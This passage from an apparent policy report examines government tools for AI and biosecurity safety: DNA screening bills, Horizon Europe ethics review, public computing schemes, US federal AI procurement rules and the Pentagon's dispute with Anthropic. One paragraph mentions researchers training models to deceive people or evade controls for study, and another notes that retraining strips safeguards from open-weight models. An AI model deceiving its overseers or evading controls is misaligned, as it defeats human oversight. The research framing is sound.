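Congress is considering such a law. Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers whether or not the buyer had federal funding. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. In June 2026 scientists, technology executives and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for mandatory screening. They included the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

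Major American suppliers support legislation too, since they already pay for screening and a law would make their competitors pay as well. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed law could protect large companies from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027.

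The EU may be the first to make screening compulsory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require it of every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University cautions that screening is one safeguard among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

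### Ethics review in Horizon Europe

The EU applies a safety condition directly to AI research it funds. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of more than €90 billion and requires applicants to assess the ethical issues in their own projects.

Applicants must state on the application form whether their project will develop, deploy or use AI. Those who answer yes must explain what could go wrong and what they will do about it. In its guidance, the Commission tells them to consider, for example, whether the system could discriminate against people, influence human decisions, deceive its users or form part of a weapon. This process is broader than AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophic misuse, and it does not require a standard test of what a model can do.

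The Commission, or the EU agency running the grant, then screens proposals with the help of independent ethics experts, and sends those with serious or complex issues for a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project, clear it with conditions or withhold clearance. Their conditions become part of the grant agreement. A project might have to appoint an outside ethics adviser or submit a risk assessment before it starts testing on people. The Commission can check on the work later, and the regulation behind the programme requires it to reject or end projects that are ethically unacceptable.

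It is unclear how often the ethics review changes AI projects, because the Commission does not appear to publish regular figures for AI. Outright refusals on ethical grounds seem rare across the programme, perhaps because applicants expect a review and design acceptable projects, or because reviewers seldom object to much. The review is more likely to affect projects through extra conditions than through refusals, but counting those conditions would not show whether researchers went on to build safer systems.

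The review covers research that the EU's AI Act does not. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research, so the grant agreement may contain the only AI-specific duties for those projects. A company that pays for the same research itself has no such agreement, unless it wants something else from a public body, such as time on a publicly funded supercomputer.

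## Publicly funded computing power

The United States, Britain, the EU and India each give researchers and small companies time on publicly funded computers, and some of the access rules contain safety or security terms. Most allocations are far too small to train a leading AI model, so these terms mainly affect academics and start-ups. The EU is also helping to pay for much larger "gigafactories", which could train such a model and will have to screen their users.

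Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Researchers need the same chips to study large models, for example to test whether a model's safeguards survive retraining. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour (one chip running for one hour), a project that needs a million GPU hours would cost $2 million, which few university laboratories could pay. A government that offers this computing time for free can therefore ask for something in return.

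### What the four schemes offer

The US scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools computers, data and models from public bodies and more than 25 private-sector partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the scheme, which has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. According to Bruch (2026), NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre. Granted AI, a grant-listing service, values a typical allocation at $30,000 to $500,000.

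Britain's AI Research Resource consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), which also mentions a £1 billion plan to expand national capacity twenty-fold in five years. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes two quick routes to computing time, one for up to 10,000 GPU hours and one for up to 20,000, and a competitive route for 50,000 to 1.4 million.

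In the EU, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers together with participating countries. It counts 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. Each is a supercomputer suited to AI, with staff to help users. Small firms can get up to 50,000 GPU hours through *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, with approval in four working days. They can apply separately for more.

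The gigafactories would be several times more powerful than the largest AI Factory, which has computing power equal to about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), four would have the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100s and three at least 100,000. Private consortia would pay most of the cost, at least €4–5 billion each. The EU would buy computing time worth up to 17% of what each consortium spends on computing equipment, and participating countries would at least match that. Bids for the three larger sites closed on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the other four to February 2027.

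India's government subsidises time on chips that private companies own. The programme has 38,231 GPUs available and 190 approved projects, according to the March 2026 report *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs*. The government has announced another 20,000 GPUs. PIB, its press office, puts the price at ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar.

| Scheme | Who can apply | Price to users |
|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | US researchers and educators, and small firms with existing federal grants | Free |
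| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers, companies and public bodies | Free, but companies must fund part of the project |
| EU AI Factories | Companies, researchers and public bodies in the EU and associated countries | Free through EuroHPC calls |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Users worldwide, subject to screening | Bidders propose prices |
| IndiaAI | Indian academics, students, start-ups, other small firms and government bodies | Subsidised |

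### Paying for safety research

A government can promote AI safety by giving computing power to people who work on safety. When the NAIRR pilot opened in 2024, it gave priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The grant that paid for Isambard-AI puts AI safety research first among the machine's purposes, according to the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*. Yet the six priority areas in the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, included fusion energy and medical research but not AI safety.

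The Alignment Project, a fund the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, is a clearer example. It supports research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also provide cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, so academics can run experiments they could not otherwise afford.

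OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Their involvement gives researchers better tools but also makes the fund partly dependent on companies whose products its grantees may criticise.

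The fund probably leads to more alignment research, although some recipients would have done similar work anyway. It does not oblige developers to use the results. It may also be short-lived. In February 2026 the government said a second round was due to open, but the AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme unlikely this year and expects to offer other academic grants instead.

### Rules for every project

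A government can also require safe conduct on every project that uses its computers. The EU has the broadest rule of this kind. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024), only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible for time on the EU's AI supercomputers. EuroHPC staff cannot drop the rule, because only the Council can amend the regulation.

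The regulation does not define "trustworthy" or "ethical", however. For small requests, EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) gives staff at most two working days to check an applicant's eligibility and technical plans. For a broader AI call, EuroHPC JU (2025) listed the criteria as excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Users generally promise to acknowledge the computer in publications, help with events and submit a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Horizon Europe's ethics review can impose much heavier commitments.

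In Britain's open access call, ethical and responsible research is one of four assessment criteria. Applicants assess one another's proposals, reviewing up to five each, and may know little about AI safety. Successful applicants must also accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which require them to obey the EU's AI Act where it applies, any British AI laws, and government guidance on AI. Users have to obey the law anyway, but the terms also bind them to guidance that might otherwise be voluntary.

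Bristol can enforce its terms more easily than most grant-makers can. It may demand information about a user's data and results, stop a program while it is running, and close the account after a serious breach. These powers make violations easier to detect and let the university penalize them immediately. But the university has much less to withhold once a user has finished training a model and copied it elsewhere. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online, so future managers could weaken them without legislation.

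In India, IndiaAI automatically approves registered users' requests for under 5,000 GPU hours, and a committee reviews larger ones. Its security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and regular audits, mostly protect accounts and services. India asked more of companies applying to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The news outlet Janmabhumi reported that their proposals had to include safeguards against bias and mechanisms for ethical AI.

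The start-up Sarvam received the largest subsidy at the time, worth ₹987 million, for 4,096 H100s over six months. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*, the government provided the computing power in exchange for equity. Sarvam agreed to release its models openly after a prominent entrepreneur asked why a taxpayer-funded project should stay closed. Public criticism, rather than a term of the subsidy, seems to have prompted this.

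### Keeping some users out

Access rules can also exclude people whom a government does not trust. Users of Isambard-AI must comply with British and American export controls, and nationals of certain countries face special restrictions. They may exchange data only with approved locations. The terms also ban commercial use, which would prevent a company from training its next product there. However, the open access call welcomes industrial research, and it is unclear how strictly Bristol applies the ban.

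The gigafactory tender goes further by requiring operators to screen requests for access and a public governance body to approve any agreement with a non-EU organisation that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. EuroHPC JU applies the screening to the entire facility, including chips that a large cloud company rents and resells to its own customers. The conditions attached to a minority public contribution would thus also govern access to privately funded capacity, much as NIH's biosafety rules cover private projects at institutions that take its money.

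The contract also requires operators to comply with the AI Act, which they would have to do anyway. Screening users adds more. It may keep a hostile user away from powerful chips, which is also an aim of licence conditions on foreign data centres, but it does not make the approved users' models any safer.

### How far a public allocation goes

Leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. A conservative benchmark is the threshold in California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Current leading models may need several times that.

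An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, assuming it achieves 40% of its rated peak. That is about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU hours.

| Computing power | GPU hours | Share of 69 million |
|---|---|---|
| Largest EU Fast Lane allocation | 50,000 | 0.07% |
| Largest UK open access allocation | 1.4 million | 2% |
| All allocations in the 2026 UK call | 8 million | 12% |
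| Sarvam's subsidised chips, used continuously for six months | 18 million | 26% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 69% |
| A 100,000-chip gigafactory for a year | 876 million | Nearly 13 times |

A frontier developer would gain almost nothing from the largest UK allocation, so it has no reason to accept a demanding safety condition to get it. Even the whole of Isambard-AI would take almost a year and a half to reach the benchmark. The existing schemes have influence over researchers and small firms, for whom a million GPU hours is a lot.

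Some projects that use publicly funded computing power could still be dangerous. Evo 2, which researchers have used to design viruses, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about as many as the largest UK allocation provides. Engineering biology is one of the priority areas in the UK's call for applications. Users can also remove the safeguards from a powerful model whose weights are public by retraining it, which takes far less computing power than training such a model from scratch.

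A gigafactory using all 100,000 of its chips could reach the benchmark in 29 days. Public bodies will buy only part of its time, but under the tender, operators should try to make room for exceptionally large jobs, such as training a foundation model, in one undivided block. A European developer without its own data centre might accept demanding terms for such access, but the leading American companies could refuse because they have other sources of computing power.

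### Making large allocations depend on safety tests

None of the terms described above requires a user to test a model for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the task force that designed NAIRR recommended vetting proposed research with advice from an ethics board, mainly to protect privacy and civil rights. A stronger condition would require anyone who receives more than, say, a million GPU hours to test the finished model for dangerous abilities and send the results to a public institute before releasing the model.

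Users are more likely to go elsewhere if the required tests cost a lot compared with the value of their allocation. At $2 an hour, 1.4 million GPU hours are worth $2.8 million, so a user who spent $200,000 on testing would still gain $2.6 million. For an allocation of 50,000 GPU hours, worth $100,000, the same tests would cost twice as much as the computing was worth. Requiring tests only for large allocations would avoid driving small projects away, though a well-funded company might still pay for private computing to avoid delay or disclosure.

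The condition could also burden small developers while the richest, which own or rent data centres, avoid it. Laws such as SB 53 already impose duties on the largest developers, so a condition on public computing would reach some of the smaller ones they don't cover. Governments could reduce the burden by testing models themselves for free, provided they had enough staff to avoid long queues. EU law already directs AI Factories to help users test and evaluate their models, and the AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff.

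Safety researchers might object too. Some deliberately train models to deceive people or evade controls so they can learn how to detect such behaviour. A rule that cut off any project whose model failed a test would stop this work. Requiring researchers to store such models securely, and not to release them, would address the danger without blocking the research.

Timing is a harder problem, because a user has already used the computing time before the final model is ready for testing and could then ignore the results. The operator could release the computing time in stages and test intermediate versions, but after the last stage it could only threaten to deny future access. That threat would work better on a university that applies every year than on a start-up that needs one large training run.

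The schemes mostly publicise how many processors and hours they have provided and how many projects they have supported. These figures do not show whether the schemes' terms made anyone's work safer. Britain is well placed to test this because it already chooses partly at random among strong applications. It could attach a testing requirement to a random half of the large awards, then compare how recipients with and without the requirement tested, secured and released their models.

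## US government purchasing rules for AI

A company that trains leading AI models gains little from free computing time, but it may still want to sell to the government. Federal agencies set terms for the AI they buy. The Biden administration focused on testing systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration kept much of that and also demanded language models without "ideological" bias. A contract clause that took effect in October 2026 lets the government test a supplier's model and stop using it at any time.

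### How a buyer's terms spread

A procurement condition (a term that a supplier must accept to sell to a government) covers only what the government buys. It can still change what other customers get if the supplier finds it cheaper to sell one version of its product than two.

Suppose a developer makes $50 million a year from federal sales, and the government begins requiring an extra safety test. Testing the model it sells to everyone would cost $2 million, while keeping a separate federal version would cost $5 million. The developer tests the common model, and all its customers benefit. But suppose the government instead requires the model to avoid certain topics, and applying this to the common model would lose the developer $100 million in sales to private customers who dislike the change. The developer then pays $5 million for a federal version and leaves the public one unchanged.

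AI companies can often make a separate version of a model for federal accounts cheaply, by adding a filter or rewriting its system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) to change how it answers. Training a separate model costs far more. Purchasing terms about how a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities or protects its weights are therefore more likely to affect all users than terms about what the model may say.

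Contract terms can also spread through the supply chain. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another developer's model, which the company rents on terms it cannot negotiate. Under a draft federal clause, the company would have had to vouch for that developer's compliance even though it could not change the developer's conduct.

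Other buyers may copy the government's terms too. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Law Zava (2026) urged private companies to borrow the new federal clause's right to try out a replacement model and run their own tests on it. That is one commentator's advice, and most private buyers have much less bargaining power than the government.

### What federal business is worth to developers

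Leading developers have sold to civilian agencies for almost nothing. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its model Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. OpenAI had a $1 contract that ran until August 2026. The companies presumably hoped to win users and sell them more expensive products later.

The Defense Department offered more, announcing contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue was over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the full $200 million would have been about 1% of a year's revenue.

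These figures leave out what agencies spend on AI through cloud companies and resellers, so they understate the government's importance as a customer. But they suggest that a leading developer could afford to refuse terms it strongly disliked.

### Testing rules under Biden and Trump

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules through memoranda to agencies. In March 2024 it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, which covered how agencies use AI. That autumn it issued M-24-18, which covered how they buy it. On 3 April 2025, eleven days after M-24-18 began to apply to new solicitations, OMB replaced both memoranda with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying.

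*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes the memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures. They bind agencies rather than companies, but an agency that must assess a system needs information from its developer, so agencies pass the duties on to suppliers through contracts.

| | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
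| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring during use | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Separate assessment of fairness between groups | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No |
| Right to choose a human decision instead | Where practicable | No |
| Deadline for agencies | December 2024 | April 2026 |

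The main safety duties therefore remained in place. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the single "high-impact" category simplified agencies' assessments but narrowed them to systems with significant consequences. The category covers AI that informs decisions about matters such as housing, credit, jobs or health, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Under either memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a required practice for a particular system.

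The administration announced a bigger change than it made. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) announced a "forward-leaning, pro-innovation" approach, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes it as saying that chief AI officers should be "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose job is to promote AI may be more willing to grant waivers, so the same written duties could result in less testing.

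OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) told agencies to protect competition and data portability so that they don't become dependent on one supplier. This matters for enforcement as well as price, because an agency can't credibly threaten to drop a model if it has no way to switch to another.

All these rules concern how a system performs in a particular job, such as whether a benefits tool wrongly rejects applicants. They do not require a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

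### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Under the order, language models that agencies buy must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published the same day, recommended contracting only with developers whose systems met a similar standard.

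OMB turned the principles into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must request four things from a supplier:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary document, such as a model card, which typically describes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guidance for users
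- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency may ask for more, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It may also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That could include changes made for state laws. Trump signed his order against those laws on the day OMB issued the memorandum.

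The agency must make the main requirements "material to eligibility and payment". If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, which also counts against the supplier when it bids for other work. A supplier that lied about a material term could face a fraud case under the False Claims Act, as a university could over DNA screening.

Most large developers already publish something like a model card, so the minimum request takes them little work to meet and probably changes little. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter AI procurement rules, objects that OMB did not specify how detailed the documents must be and that it let suppliers evaluate themselves. M-25-22, by contrast, requires independent evaluation.

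The memorandum exempts national security systems. It also requires agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok called this a "massive loophole", because most of the big developers already had contracts. The loophole shrinks as those contracts expire, but xAI's runs until about March 2027, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

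A supplier could also challenge the neutrality rule as a limit on free speech. The government would answer that it is only choosing what to buy. In the 2013 case on HIV/AIDS funding, the Supreme Court struck down a condition that reached beyond the funded programme. By that reasoning, a contract term about the model an agency buys should be easier to defend in court than one that punishes a company for what its public chatbot says.

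### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. In March 2026, it published its first draft of a standard AI clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have weakened some suppliers' safety limits. According to Baker Botts, it would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. A developer that banned surveillance uses of its model, for example, might have been unable to enforce the ban against an agency. The Defense Department similarly demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its AI.

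GSA pulled back from that licence in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The June draft still imposed duties on developers and service providers that had no federal contract of their own, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected. An Nvidia executive wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

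The final version largely reflects that view. Will (2026) found in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that its duties apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", and suppliers now have to make "reasonable efforts" to keep the model accurate and objective.

Under GSA's clause, a supplier has seven days to tell the agency about a material change that substantially weakens the model's safety guardrails, makes its answers more biased or degrades its performance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The right to test partly answers Hickok's complaint about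 self-evaluation, but GSA does not require agencies to use it.

The financial penalty is small. If an agency terminates an order for cause, the supplier's liability for the cost of removing its model is capped at 25% of that order. That is at most $500,000 on a $2 million order, and about ten cents on an order at xAI's price of $0.42. A developer has more to fear from losing later contracts and from bad publicity.

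The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some companies that had commented on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

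GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing regulations that needs no formal rulemaking. It can rescind the deviation just as easily. The agency plans a formal rule, which would take a later administration longer to repeal, but has given no date.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The largest developers have also made safety promises outside their contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

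*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that, after a meeting with the president's AI task force, the six companies were due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Accord appears to be voluntary, with no federal contract depending on it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

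Auditors could make the Accord more effective than the White House pledges of 2023 and 2024, because they can look inside a company instead of relying on what it publishes. But the company hires the auditor and may prefer a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a professional auditor, therefore calls for rules on auditors, so that careful audit firms don't lose work to careless ones.

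In the compliance model, audits raise *p*, the chance that somebody catches a broken promise, but *L*, the developer's loss if caught, is still only a loss of reputation. Agencies could raise *L* by buying only from developers whose auditors found no serious failings, which would make the promise a procurement condition. The condition's effect would be hard to separate from that of the new Illinois law, which also requires independent audits.

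### A proposed ban on Chinese models

Two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to ban China-developed AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the ban among the 12 recommendations in their joint report of 20 November 2026 on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

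The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen found Chinese models in use at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and they fear the same could happen with AI.

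A ban on Chinese models in "contract work" could affect much more than federal work. GSA's clause exempts AI that a contractor uses only internally, but such a ban might cover the coding assistant a contractor's programmers use. Contractors would then have to keep federal projects separate or give up the Chinese model altogether, and many would probably give it up because that is simpler.

Enforcement would be difficult because, as the committees point out, a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it, and later users may not know where it came from. The committees therefore also recommend an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. Price is another obstacle. The America First Policy Institute's *The Federal Government’s Ongoing Reliance on Chinese Technology Must End* supports stricter purchasing rules but accepts that federal buying cannot cancel out the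 economic forces that favour Chinese manufacturing.

GSA's clause already treats open-weight models less favourably than fully open ones. Prime contractors do not have to pass its foreign-control requirements down to models whose code and training data are public, but this exception does not cover models with only their weights public.

The wider ban is still only a recommendation. The chairmen will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January 2027, but others may still pursue the idea. In 2025, a bipartisan group proposed barring Chinese AI from federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

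### California as a buyer

In September 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop rules for buying generative AI, and the state published guidelines in March 2024. Under the guidelines, suppliers had to disclose generative AI in the products they offered, and officials had to assess the risks before buying. The guidelines resemble the federal memoranda of 2024 more than the order on "woke AI".

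The federal government may be less likely to override state purchasing standards than state AI laws. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists state procurement among the subjects that Trump's December 2025 order would leave to the states. California could therefore require safety tests in its contracts even if Congress overrode its law on frontier models.

Courts also generally give a state more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but in 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. California would find it easier to defend a rule about the AI it buys than a refusal to deal with any developer whose other products it disliked.

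### What agencies and suppliers did

Agencies have been slow to publish the information that would show whether they follow the testing rules. At the beginning of 2025, agencies outside the military and intelligence services listed 2,133 uses of AI. Hickok writes that the new administration soon removed this information from its AI website. M-25-21 kept the requirement to publish a list every year, but the government missed the November 2025 deadline, and the combined list was still incomplete in March 2026. Without a complete list, outsiders could not tell which high-impact systems agencies had tested and which they had exempted through waivers.

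Agencies had an early chance to enforce the neutrality rule with Grok. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation complained to OMB that the model had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet as of March 2026, Hickok knew of no government action in response, and the government was using Grok more widely, including on a Defense Department platform open to over 3 million people. The exemption for national security systems may cover part of that use, but not Grok's use in civilian agencies.

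There is little evidence that the rules changed suppliers' products. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. In the card it published later, the company acknowledged political bias but did not explain in detail what it had done about it. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". The evidence that suppliers influenced the rules is clearer, since GSA dropped or softened several terms of its clause after they objected.

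Agencies may also be failing to learn from one another's purchases. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs require officials to systematically collect and share lessons from AI contracts. All four agreed to do so.

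## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, remove its limits on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. A federal court in California ruled against these measures in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version of the label, issued under a different law.

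### The contract and the two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

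The military's version of Claude had looser rules than the public one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always banned the two remaining uses, but only through contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. In the compliance model, the condition Anthropic set for the government had a very low *p*.

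In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law on surveillance did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

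On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, making it a procurement condition for all suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and might also use the Defense Production Act, a law on securing supplies for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei, who had already offered to help the department move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February.

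Trump used social media to announce the government-wide ban just over an hour before the deadline. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". His formal letters reached the company on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

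### What the label does

A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract or let it run out, and buy from someone else. Everyone in the litigation, including Anthropic, accepted that the department could do this. The supplier loses a customer, but it can bid again, and other contractors can keep using its products. The label also restricts what other contractors may supply to the military, and it has no end date.

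Hegseth used two laws. The first is section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Congress passed it in 2011 after foreign spies got into military networks through malware on a USB drive. It lets the secretary bar a company from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor, if an "adversary" might sabotage those systems. He must first decide in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

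The other law, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and covers a wider range of computer and telecoms purchases. It refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. An agency must normally warn the company and hear its response before excluding it, but can act at once if there is an urgent national security need, as Hegseth did. According to Lawfare, a company can challenge such an exclusion within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

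Neither law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer conceded in March that this part of the announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the court order reprinted in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The lawyer also agreed that a contractor could use Anthropic's coding tool, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Contractors could not have learned this from Hegseth's post, and many began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

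| Measure | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or not renewing a contract | The department's own purchases | Lawful, and nobody disputes it |
| Trump's order | Use of Claude by any federal agency | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in California |
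| Section 3252 label | Claude in national security systems | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Section 4713 label | Claude in the department's computer and telecoms purchases, including through subcontractors | Upheld in Washington, with a request for rehearing |

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. Anthropic had expected only several hundred million dollars from the public sector in 2026, so much of the loss would have come from private companies that also work for the government.

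Anthropic said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures, and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were soon delayed. The company had a reason to make the harm look large. The government responded by citing news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because she had already suspended the measures in March.

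Losing a contract of this size would not have forced Anthropic to change its terms, which may be why Hegseth threatened so much more. Anthropic still refused, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. It may also have expected a court to step in, and a reputation for safety probably has some commercial value.

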